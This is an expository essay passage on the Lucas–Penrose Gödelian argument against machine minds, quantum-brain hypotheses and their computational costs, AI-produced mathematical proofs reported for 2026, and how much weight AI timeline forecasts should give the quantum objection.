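Hilary Putnam made the basic objection in 1960. Step 3 gives people no advantage, because F proves the same conditional. To conclude G(F), we also need to know that F is consistent. We may have good grounds to think so if F is a few simple axioms, but we almost certainly would not if F were a machine complicated enough to reproduce a mathematician's brain.

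Lucas argued that anyone who offers F as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including 2 + 2 = 5, and people don't believe everything. Lucas can then assert G(F). But the person who vouches for F may be wrong. And if Lucas can rely on that person's assurance, "F is consistent" can also be added to the machine's axioms, which lets the machine prove G(F) as well. The enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence, which Lucas can assert only if somebody vouches for the enlarged machine's consistency.

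In 1967 Paul Benacerraf showed that, given Gödel's theorem, we can't be a machine, know which machine we are, and know that it is consistent, all at the same time. We might still be machines that can't identify their own program or can't verify that it is consistent. Gödel had drawn a similarly limited conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that it can never solve. He favoured the first option but did not think he had proved it. The philosopher Peter Koellner later formalised the notions involved and showed that, on plausible assumptions, Gödel's either-or statement is provable but neither half can be proved or refuted.

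In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose answers that it would be strange for a mathematician to run an unknowable program. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could hunt and build shelters, so it is hard to see why it would have produced a correct but unfathomable procedure for advanced mathematics. He also considers robots that learn mathematics. Their builders would know the learning procedure, which is computable, so anyone, including the robots, could in principle derive from it an F that lists every statement the robots regard as beyond doubt. If the robots trusted their firmest conclusions, they would have to accept G(F), which is not on the list.

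Today's language models come close to Penrose's robots, since their developers have the complete program and all its learned parameters, and in that sense know exactly which F they are dealing with. But the developers do not know that F's output is consistent, and usually it isn't. One could restrict F to the model's most confident conclusions, but somebody would still have to show that those conclusions never conflict. Penrose's robots avoid this problem only by trusting their own conclusions.

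### Mathematicians who make mistakes

People have been certain of systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent decades deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that one of these laws leads to a contradiction, because it allows a set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it didn't.

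Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument is about what they would accept after enough checking. The argument then applies to an idealised community that never stops checking, rather than to actual mathematicians. Nobody knows whether this community's conclusions would be consistent, and a machine that rechecks its work could be idealised in the same way.

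Turing had already noted in 1947 that a machine that must be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but not what a program may print. A program that makes conjectures, tests them and drops the bad ones can assert G(F) and be right. It can also be wrong, as a person can.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presses this point in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013), asking why the computer has to stay inside a fixed system while the person may rely on a hunch that the system is consistent. If hunches count, both can assert G(F), and if only proofs count, neither can. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley had earlier illustrated how little such a limit means with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that hardly makes his mind inferior to theirs.

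### The 1994 version

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, intended to work without prior knowledge that F is consistent. *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets it out in steps. A mathematician supposes that she is F. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F together with the assumption "I am F". On the same supposition F′ is also sound, so she concludes that G(F′) is true. But F′ can prove everything she can infer once she supposes that she is F, and it cannot prove G(F′). This is a contradiction, so she is not F.

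This version replaces "we know that F is consistent" with "I know that I am sound", which seems far less questionable. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that this assumption leads to the contradiction even without F. Suppose a mathematician knows that she is sound, and let K be a sentence stating that she is never certain of K. If she were certain of K, she would be certain of something false. Since she knows that she is sound, she concludes that she is not certain of K. But that is what K states, so she is now certain of K. The argument doesn't involve a machine, so a mind that can think about its own beliefs in this way can't be certain of its own soundness, whether or not it is a computer.

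Penrose answered in 1996 that he needs this certainty only for a narrow class of statements with a clear-cut meaning, such as the statement that a particular computation never stops. This restriction excludes K. But his argument also requires the mathematician to reason from "I am F", which is a statement about herself rather than a computation, so it is doubtful that the argument still works under the restriction.

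Also in 1995, the logician Solomon Feferman found a number of technical errors in Penrose's handling of Gödel's theorems, although he thought most of them repairable. His larger complaint was that mathematicians don't work like a machine that prints theorems from fixed axioms. They use analogies, pictures and trial and error, and they write the formal proof afterwards, if ever. Feferman shared Penrose's conclusion and found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

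### From logic to new physics

Even if the argument succeeded, Penrose would still need his second step, which is an inference by elimination. Computers can simulate the known laws of physics, at least approximately, so an uncomputable mind must depend on a law that physicists have not found. He thinks this law governs the collapse of a superposition, which he considers the largest gap in current physics.

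The logical argument contains no physics, so it gives no reason to choose collapse over any other unknown process. Collapse as physicists know it also doesn't meet the argument's requirements. In standard quantum theory the outcome of a collapse is random, and in 1956 Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved that random numbers do not help a computer to solve uncomputable problems. If a randomised program gives the right answer more than half the time, an ordinary program can work through all the random choices and find the most common answer. Penrose therefore needs outcomes that no computer could predict and that also carry information about mathematical truth. He points out that some problems about four-dimensional spaces are uncomputable, and that a theory of quantum gravity might involve such spaces. This suggests where to look, but he has no equation that would produce the outcomes.

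Another difficulty is that Gödel's reasoning applies to more than computers. Turing described hypothetical machines that can consult an "oracle", which answers an uncomputable question such as whether a given program ever stops. Each of these machines has its own Gödel sentence. If the Lucas–Penrose argument showed that people are not computers, the same steps would show that they are not oracle machines either. Adding one uncomputable ingredient to the brain would therefore not explain their mathematical ability. Penrose acknowledges this in *Shadows of the Mind* and concludes that the missing physics must be even subtler. A simpler explanation for why the argument rules out every candidate is that one of its premises is false.

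No record of human achievement could confirm the argument's first step, that human mathematical ability is not computable. People have proved a finite number of theorems, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. The claim applies to an ideal mathematician with unlimited time, but general AI has to match only real mathematicians.

### What machines proved in 2026

Gödel's theorem never prevented machines from proving the theorems people care about. If a statement has a proof in F, the machine that lists F's theorems will eventually print it. Listing them is far too slow in practice because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length, so a useful machine has to find proofs without trying everything. Penrose holds that doing real mathematics takes understanding, which computers lack. His example in *Shadows of the Mind* was a chess position in which a wall of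 locked pawns guaranteed a draw. Deep Thought, a leading program of the time, captured a rook, which opened the wall and ruined its position. The mathematician Keith Devlin, writing after ChatGPT's release, argued that humans can solve some problems that AI cannot, and suggested the Riemann hypothesis as a possible example.

Results from 2026 contradicted that expectation. In October OpenAI released a model's results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that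 his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper horribly written and unreadable without AI help, but said that it invents a "completely new bizarre code". Such proofs use codes to spread an answer over many bits, so that a test of a few bits can catch a false one. Her complaints about the writing make her judgement that the idea is new more credible.

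In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It compares two functions of a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have a huge number of terms when the grid is large. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only about n³ steps for an n × n grid, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least

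exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

steps, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI's has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n for every k, so no polynomial shortcut exists. The proofs exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent is simply the determinant.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread almost as evenly as chance would allow. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, and the hypothesis implies that such gaps stay within roughly the square root of the range, here 1,000. An AI proof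 of a weaker version came out earlier in the autumn, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked out how that proof works.

The human contribution to these results varied. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding. That reply is harder to make for the October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The models learned from human mathematics, but this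 does not distinguish them from human mathematicians, who did too.

The claim that machines without understanding cannot do creative mathematics is therefore hard to defend. Either the models lack understanding and creative mathematics does not require it, or they have some understanding and a computer can have it.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that the AI proofs are not real proofs, because a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Written out, the Riemann proof would run to about 60,000 pages (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), and the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said of it that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects it to take people years to distil the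 ideas. The objection is fair about what mathematicians want, but Penrose's claim was about which truths a machine can reach, and a machine has reached this one. The weaker result also shows that an AI proof can become intelligible once experts have worked on it.

These theorems leave the logical argument untouched, because each has a proof in some formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines can produce such proofs. But the checking of the Riemann proof does bear on their disputed premise. Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean's core have in the past allowed proofs of 0 = 1. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers therefore ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these have been proved never to accept a false theorem, but that proof assumes set theory. Mathematicians thus tested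 the formal system's reliability from outside, using another system they already trusted, and none of them claimed simply to see that it was consistent.

### Artificial cleverness

Penrose's recent statements emphasise consciousness. In a video interview summarised by TubeGraph, he says that "intelligence requires consciousness" and that today's computers will never have it, because consciousness is not computation. He prefers to call current systems "artificial cleverness". He compares them to mathematics students who are good at repeating what they have learned without understanding it, and says that AI does not "know what it is doing". His 2024 conversation for FQxI took place before the proofs of 2026, so it cannot be a response to them.

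Those proofs can't refute the claim that Claude has no conscious understanding. If intelligence requires consciousness by definition, a machine that outdid every mathematician would still count only as clever, and none of its achievements could be evidence against Penrose. But general AI is defined only by what a machine can do, so artificial cleverness would be enough to achieve it.

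## What a quantum brain would imply for building general AI

If experiments had shown that a quantum process changes what neurons signal, its importance for machines would depend on what it did. It might add randomness, carry out small calculations inside single cells, run a large calculation across many cells, or do something that no computer can. The last step of the quantum objection, that classical machines cannot do the same work another way with feasible resources, is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

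### Quantum events as noise

In the mildest case, quantum events influence whether a channel opens or a vesicle releases its contents, and the brain amplifies some of them into different decisions, as Jedlicka suggests. A machine would then need random numbers. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a plan for copying a brain in software, proposes adding noise to the simulation for this purpose.

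Generating random numbers takes little computation. In the endnotes to Open Philanthropy's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), the computer scientist Paul Christiano estimates that simulating the random release of ten vesicles takes about as much energy as one floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic on two numbers. Simple models already spend about one FLOP on each spike that reaches a synapse, so adding the randomness would roughly double the energy they use.

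The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether a simple random draw is enough to model a synapse, since synapses might control their randomness in complicated ways. If they do, modellers would need a better description of the synapse, but not a quantum computer. Standard programs produce numbers that only look random, but anyone who thinks the brain needs truly random numbers can buy a chip that generates them from quantum events.

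### Small quantum calculations inside neurons

If each neuron contained a few qubits that stayed coherent, calculated something and passed on a definite result, a classical computer could simulate them exactly by storing all 2ᵏ amplitudes of each neuron's k-qubit state.

| Qubits | Weights to store | Memory at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 17 gigabytes |
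| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 18 million gigabytes |

Simulating an operation on the qubits requires updating all the weights, so the work grows at the same rate as the memory. Ten qubits multiply the work for each operation by about a thousand, and 50 multiply it by about 10¹⁵. In late 2025, the Jülich research centre in Germany needed one of the world's fastest supercomputers to simulate a single set of 50 qubits.

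Small modules remain manageable to simulate because they are isolated. If neurons exchange only classical signals, a simulation can treat each module separately, and the total number of weights is the sum across modules. With ten qubits in each of 10¹¹ neurons, that makes about 10¹⁴ weights. If all these qubits were entangled with one another, the numbers would multiply instead, and simulating the same brain would take 2 to the power of 10¹² weights.

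A machine also doesn't need an exact simulation of a quantum module, only the probability that each input pattern of bits produces each output pattern. If a ten-qubit module takes in ten bits, outputs ten and resets each time, a table of about a million probabilities describes its behavior. A computer could calculate the table once and then look up the probabilities for each input.

Fisher's Posner molecules fall within this range, since the six phosphorus spins of one cluster have 64 basic states and those of a bound pair have 4,096. They would fall outside it if entanglement linked many clusters in many neurons. Fifty qubits in every neuron would also be too many to simulate exactly, although shortcuts exist when qubits are weakly entangled or often lose coherence, as they probably would in warm tissue.

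### What a large quantum computation could add

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to copy a brain that computes with its microtubules. They assumed one qubit for each of its roughly 10¹⁶ microtubules. Simulating the whole system on a classical computer would take 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ weights, which is physically impossible. If the entanglement stayed inside each cell, the copy would need 10¹¹ connected quantum computers of 130,000 qubits each. They concluded that such an emulation would be much more complex but still possible with the right quantum computer.

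A machine that matches the brain's abilities without copying how it works would need quantum hardware only for tasks where a quantum computer is much faster. For most tasks, nobody knows of a large quantum speedup.

Lov Grover's 1996 method for searching unordered lists gives the most widely applicable gain. A classical computer must check about N/2 entries on average to find one marked entry among N. Grover's method starts with equal weights on all entries. Each step reverses the sign of the marked entry's weight, then replaces every weight w with 2m − w, where m is the average of the weights.

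With four entries, each weight starts at ½. Reversing the sign of the marked entry's weight gives ½, ½, ½ and −½, whose average is ¼. Replacing each weight with twice the average minus itself then gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a measurement is certain to find the marked entry after one step. A longer list of N entries takes about 0.79√N steps. For a trillion entries, that is about 790,000 steps instead of 500 billion checks.

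This gain is called quadratic because the number of classical checks grows as the square of the number of quantum steps. In 1997 Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better on an unordered list. A quantum brain therefore could not simply try every possibility at once and pick the best.

Classical machines could still match a brain that had a quadratic quantum speedup. Suppose the brain kept its qubits coherent for a full second, 40 times as long as the 25 milliseconds in Orch OR, and took one step every microsecond. It could search about 1.6 trillion possibilities in that second. A classical machine would need about 800 billion checks on average. A modern AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it could use more than a thousand operations on each check and still finish within a second.

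Exponential gains are much larger but rare. Shor's factoring method achieves one by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can divide the powers of 7 by 15, which leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 that then repeat. The pattern's length is four. Half of that is two, and 7² is 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long to find step by step. A quantum computer puts a huge range of powers into superposition and makes the weights of wrong pattern lengths cancel.

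Similar methods break other codes, and quantum computers should also be much faster at simulating molecules and materials. Some apparent exponential speedups on tasks closer to AI have turned out to be smaller. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical method for recommending products to customers, which showed that a well-known quantum method had no exponential advantage.

People are bad at the tasks with known exponential quantum speedups, such as factoring and calculating the energy of a molecule. In theory, a neuron could still do a hard calculation and output only a few spikes. Christiano points out that it might receive a difficult logical puzzle through its synapses and send back only the answer. But most computer scientists doubt that quantum computers can solve such puzzles efficiently in general, so quantum computation would not explain how the neuron did it.

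In the forum discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, the best argument one participant found for needing it came from chemistry, because exactly simulating a brain gets exponentially harder as the number of atoms grows. The same participant expected acceptable approximations to exist. This fits the track record of neuron models, which leave out individual atoms.

### Quantum hardware

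If some human ability depended on a large quantum speed-up, general AI would require quantum computers that can run long calculations reliably. Today's qubits are too error-prone for that, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit.

In December 2024 Google reported a logical qubit made from 101 physical ones, with an error in about 0.14% of its correction cycles. Each enlargement of the code roughly halved the error rate. At that pace, reducing errors to one in a million cycles would take about 1,500 physical qubits. In November 2025 Quantinuum introduced Helios, a quantum computer with 98 higher-quality physical qubits, and made 48 logical qubits from them.

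Useful calculations need far more qubits. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take just under a million physical qubits and less than a week. That is far beyond any machine in late 2026. IBM has published plans for machines with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and 2,000 in 2033.

An ability that required a few thousand reliable qubits might therefore delay general AI by about a decade, and an ordinary AI system could use a quantum computer for only that part of its work. An ability that required 130,000 qubits in every neuron would delay it much longer. But if the brain computed this way at body temperature, engineers would know that large quantum computers don't need extreme cold, and they would have a design to study. Small diamond devices with a few qubits already work at room temperature.

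### A process that no computer can carry out

If the brain did something uncomputable, as Penrose believes, neither a laptop nor a quantum computer could reproduce it, because a laptop with enough time and memory could simulate the quantum computer by tracking all its weights.

Engineers would first need the physics that Penrose thinks is missing. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson recalls that Penrose corrected him for calling it quantum gravity. Penrose prefers "gravitized quantum mechanics" because the usual name builds in an assumption he rejects. He has said that people might one day build a device that uses this physics, but it would not be a computer in today's sense. Nobody can predict when such a device could be built while its basic law is unknown, so this is the only case in which "impossible on any known computer" would be the right description.

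Even then, the uncomputable step would have to matter for behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brain activity is computable, or that any uncomputable part has no functionally relevant effect on what the person does. They also consider whether a brain might exceed computers by using continuous quantities with unlimited precision. Noise makes that implausible. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, whom Open Philanthropy quotes, doubts that a neuron's variables can take more than about 100 distinguishable values. A computer can store one of 100 values in seven bits.

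An uncomputable problem can also have many solvable cases. Software tools can determine whether many real-world programs will eventually stop, although no tool can do so for all programs. People cannot settle every case either, so a machine might match human performance on a problem that neither can solve in general.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an uncomputable process in the brain might be hard to detect. Repeated failures to emulate a brain would be some evidence for such a process if nothing else explained them. This test has hardly begun, because nobody has enough data on a human brain to try emulating one.

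### How the brain's computing power entered forecasts

Early forecasters asked when computers would be as powerful as a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's power from the retina, which sends signals to the brain through about a million fibres. He assumed that each fibre carries ten detections of an edge or movement per second and that each detection takes 100 calculations, which makes 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. By his figures, the brain is about 100,000 times heavier than the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain.

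Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain. They estimated that a network of simple spiking neurons would need 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second and a detailed electrical model 10²². They expected a million dollars to buy enough computing power for the first between 2019 and 2042 and for the second between 2033 and 2068, depending on how fast hardware improved. They gave no estimate of computing power or date for the quantum level. This did not affect their main forecast, because most experts at their workshop expected a level between spiking networks and cell chemistry to be enough.

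Carlsmith collected evidence from more than 30 experts. His main method estimated that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at the brain's synapses per second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second is enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. He left quantum proposals out of the calculation and mentioned them in an endnote, alongside objections from Tegmark and from Litt and colleagues.

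Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's estimate in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She asked how much computing it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, and when somebody could afford it. One of her six anchors was the brain's computation during childhood, 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOPs. Another was the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOPs. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Like Carlsmith, she left out quantum effects. The possibility of a quantum brain would have to fall within the 10% probability that she did not assign to any anchor.

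These estimates are now mostly of historical interest. They were useful when no AI system came close to general ability and the brain was the only available comparison. Forecasters now extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, the growth of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, and they estimate how much AI will speed up its own development. These methods don't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. A quantum brain would affect these forecasts only if AI progress stopped at abilities that depend on quantum processes.

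### An example with 10¹⁶ operations per neuron

The older method still shows how much the quantum objection could delay a forecast. Hameroff has claimed that a single neuron performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, based on 10⁹ tubulins that each switch 10⁷ times per second. That is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, the total is

10¹¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁷ operations per second,

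which is 10¹² times Carlsmith's figure. Since 2⁴⁰ is about 10¹², the gap is 40 doublings.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest AI models grows by a factor of four to five each year, doubling every five to six months. At that rate, 40 doublings take 17 to 20 years. The table uses two doublings a year and treats one operation as one FLOP.

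| Assumption about the brain | FLOPs per second | Doublings above 10¹⁵ | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Random numbers at every synapse | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten qubits behind every operation | 10¹⁸ | 10 | 5 |
| Hameroff's figure for each neuron | 10²⁷ | 40 | 20 |
| Fifty qubits behind every operation | 10³⁰ | 50 | 25 |

The years are the delay added to a forecast that assumes general AI needs hardware as powerful as a brain. They are not counted from today, because hardware passed 10¹⁵ operations per second long ago. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips performs about 10²⁰, which is 23 doublings, or about 12 years, short of Hameroff's total.

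The growth rate is unlikely to last that long, because much of it comes from rising spending. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles only every two years or so, and 40 doublings at that pace would take about 80 years. Reaching 10²⁷ would also take a trillion H100s, which would use about 700 terawatts of power, some 35 times what the whole world uses now.

The same problem makes Hameroff's figure doubtful for the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. At Hameroff's 10²⁷ operations per second, each operation would have only 2 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, about 150,000 times less than erasing a bit requires.

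Operations that erase no information can avoid this limit, and quantum operations erase none until a measurement is made. But the physicists Carlsmith consulted doubted that anything as warm and noisy as the brain computes this way. A single spike in the cortex uses at least 10 billion times the thermal energy of a molecule.

The count also gives strange results for small animals. The nematode worm's 302 neurons would perform 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, 3,000 times Carlsmith's estimate for a person. Hameroff's co-author Tuszyński made a similar estimate of 10²⁸ operations per second for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom objected that a large brain would seem unnecessary if each neuron had so much computing power, especially as neurons use a lot of energy.

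Hameroff's figure counts how often proteins might change state, not how many useful steps of a calculation they perform. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) also looks below the level of the neuron, basing its estimate on superradiance in protein fibres and physical limits on computing speed. Such limits are extremely loose. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of any matter, even sand, could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its energy went into computing, so a high limit does not show that a system can think.

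### Whether a machine needs the brain's method

None of these totals apply to a machine that reaches the same abilities in another way. Carlsmith writes that it doesn't matter for timelines whether AI systems are brain-like. He considers the brain the only physical system known to do everything people can do, but far from the only possible one. Evolution had to build it from living cells that grow, repair themselves and run on food, but engineers don't.

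The opposing argument also starts from the fact that the brain is the only general intelligence anyone has observed. For decades it was the best evidence that general intelligence is physically possible with modest energy use, and many people inferred that a large enough classical computer could have it too. If the brain used quantum computation, this evidence would apply only to machines that do the same. Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ is probably enough computation would no longer hold, because it assumes that a classical model of neurons captures what matters.

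Neuroscientists could also have overlooked such a process. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. They could observe and change every part of it, yet the methods failed to reveal how the chip processes information. The brain is far more complicated and harder to observe.

This argument was stronger when the brain was the only evidence about what classical machines could do. Computers without quantum hardware now write software, hold conversations and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Classical machines can therefore do these kinds of work with a feasible amount of computation, however the brain does them. The quantum objection can still apply to abilities that machines lack, such as completing a long, loosely defined project well. Its defenders would have to explain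 why that ability, unlike proving theorems, needs a quantum speed-up or an uncomputable step, and no known quantum algorithm offers a large gain on anything like it.

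## How much weight forecasts should give the objection

A timeline is a set of probabilities, so a forecaster can allow for the quantum objection without deciding whether it is true. The forecaster needs only a probability that the objection is right and an estimate of how long it would delay general AI if it is.

### Multiplying the five links

The objection needs every link in its chain, so its probability is a product:

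P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the probability that a suitable quantum state forms in neurons. Each later p is the probability that its link holds, given that all the earlier links hold. For example, p₃ is the probability that the state changes spiking, given that it exists and lasts long enough to be useful.

Ignoring the "given" can make the product far too small, because the links may share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that natural selection has produced cells that control quantum states well. Suppose also that each of the first four links is 80% likely if it has and 10% likely if it hasn't. Each link then has an overall probability of 10.7%, and multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.013%. But the probability that all four hold is 0.01 × 0.8⁴ + 0.99 × 0.1⁴, or 0.42%, which is 32 times as large.

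The probabilities below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and well-informed people could choose others. These probabilities also leave out what AI systems can already do, which is added afterwards as separate evidence.

| Link, given the earlier ones | Sceptic | Undecided | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A suitable quantum state forms | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 2. It lasts long enough | 10% | 30% | 70% |
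| 3. It changes spiking | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 4. General intelligence needs the change | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 5. Classical machines have no feasible substitute | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Product | 0.001% | 0.06% | 4.5% |

The sympathiser accepts the results of the microtubule and xenon experiments and expects shielding or nuclear spins to solve the decoherence problem. The sceptic points to Tegmark's estimates of coherence times and notes that nobody has seen a quantum state alter a neuron's spike. Even the sympathiser doubts link 5, because known quantum algorithms offer very large gains on only a few tasks, and people are bad at those tasks.

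The two never differ by more than a factor of eight on any single link, but their products differ by a factor of about 4,500. Someone who wants the objection to look negligible or respectable can make it look that way through small adjustments that each seem reasonable.

The sceptic's result of one in 100,000 is also too confident, because the breakdown into links might be mistaken. For instance, the relevant physics might be so unfamiliar that the questions are badly posed. If the sceptic gives the breakdown a 5% chance of being mistaken, and the objection a 5% chance of being right in that case, this possibility adds 0.25%, which is 250 times the original result. If all three people make this allowance, the weights become about 0.25% for the sceptic, 0.3% for the undecided person and 4.5% for the sympathiser.

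### What a small weight does to a timeline

Let w be the weight on the objection, and let F(t) be the probability that general AI arrives by date t if the objection is wrong. Suppose that, if the objection is right, general AI does not arrive at all in the period the forecast covers. The combined forecast is then

(1 − w) × F(t)

so the probability of every date falls by the fraction w. The first column of figures below is an invented forecast with a median at the end of 2030.

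| General AI by the end of | w = 0 | w = 1% | w = 5% | w = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 19.8% | 19% | 16% |
| 2030 | 50% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 40% |
| 2035 | 70% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 56% |
| 2045 | 85% | 84.2% | 80.8% | 68% |
| Median | End of 2030 | February 2031 | August 2031 | Early 2034 |

Giving the objection a weight of 1% moves the median by about six weeks, and giving it the sympathiser's weight moves the median by seven or eight months. Ordinary disagreements between forecasters are much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A weight of 1% would lower each end of that range by less than one percentage point.

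The objection matters more for the later years of a forecast. Someone who sees a 5% chance of no general AI by 2100 would nearly double it, to 9.75%, after giving the objection a 5% weight. The same weight would change little about planning for the 2030s.

These figures exaggerate the effect in two ways. They treat the objection as a permanent block, but if the brain ran a known kind of quantum algorithm, the delay might be about a decade. Many forecasts also already set aside some probability for unidentified obstacles, as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report did with 10%. The quantum objection belongs in that allowance, so subtracting it separately would count it twice.

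### Where a ceiling would show

If general ability depends on a quantum process that classical machines cannot match, those machines should stop improving somewhere short of it. Each year in which they keep improving is evidence against the objection. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds ÷ L

where L is the probability of the observed record if the objection is wrong, divided by its probability if the objection is right. L is called the likelihood ratio.

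The longest consistent record comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

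Suppose that general AI has to handle projects that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings from one hour. If the objection is right but does not specify where the ceiling lies, the ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere in those 11 doublings. Models have passed 4.75 of them, and their chance of getting that far without hitting the ceiling was 6.25/11, or 57%. If the objection is wrong, there is no such ceiling. Ordinary obstacles are possible either way, so they cancel, and L is 1/0.57, or about 1.8. That lowers the sympathiser's weight from 4.5% to 2.6%.

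This calculation treats every doubling as an equal step in difficulty, which is not quite right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so starting the count at one hour avoids most of the problem.

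The horizons are also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, and L anywhere from 1.5 to 2.2.

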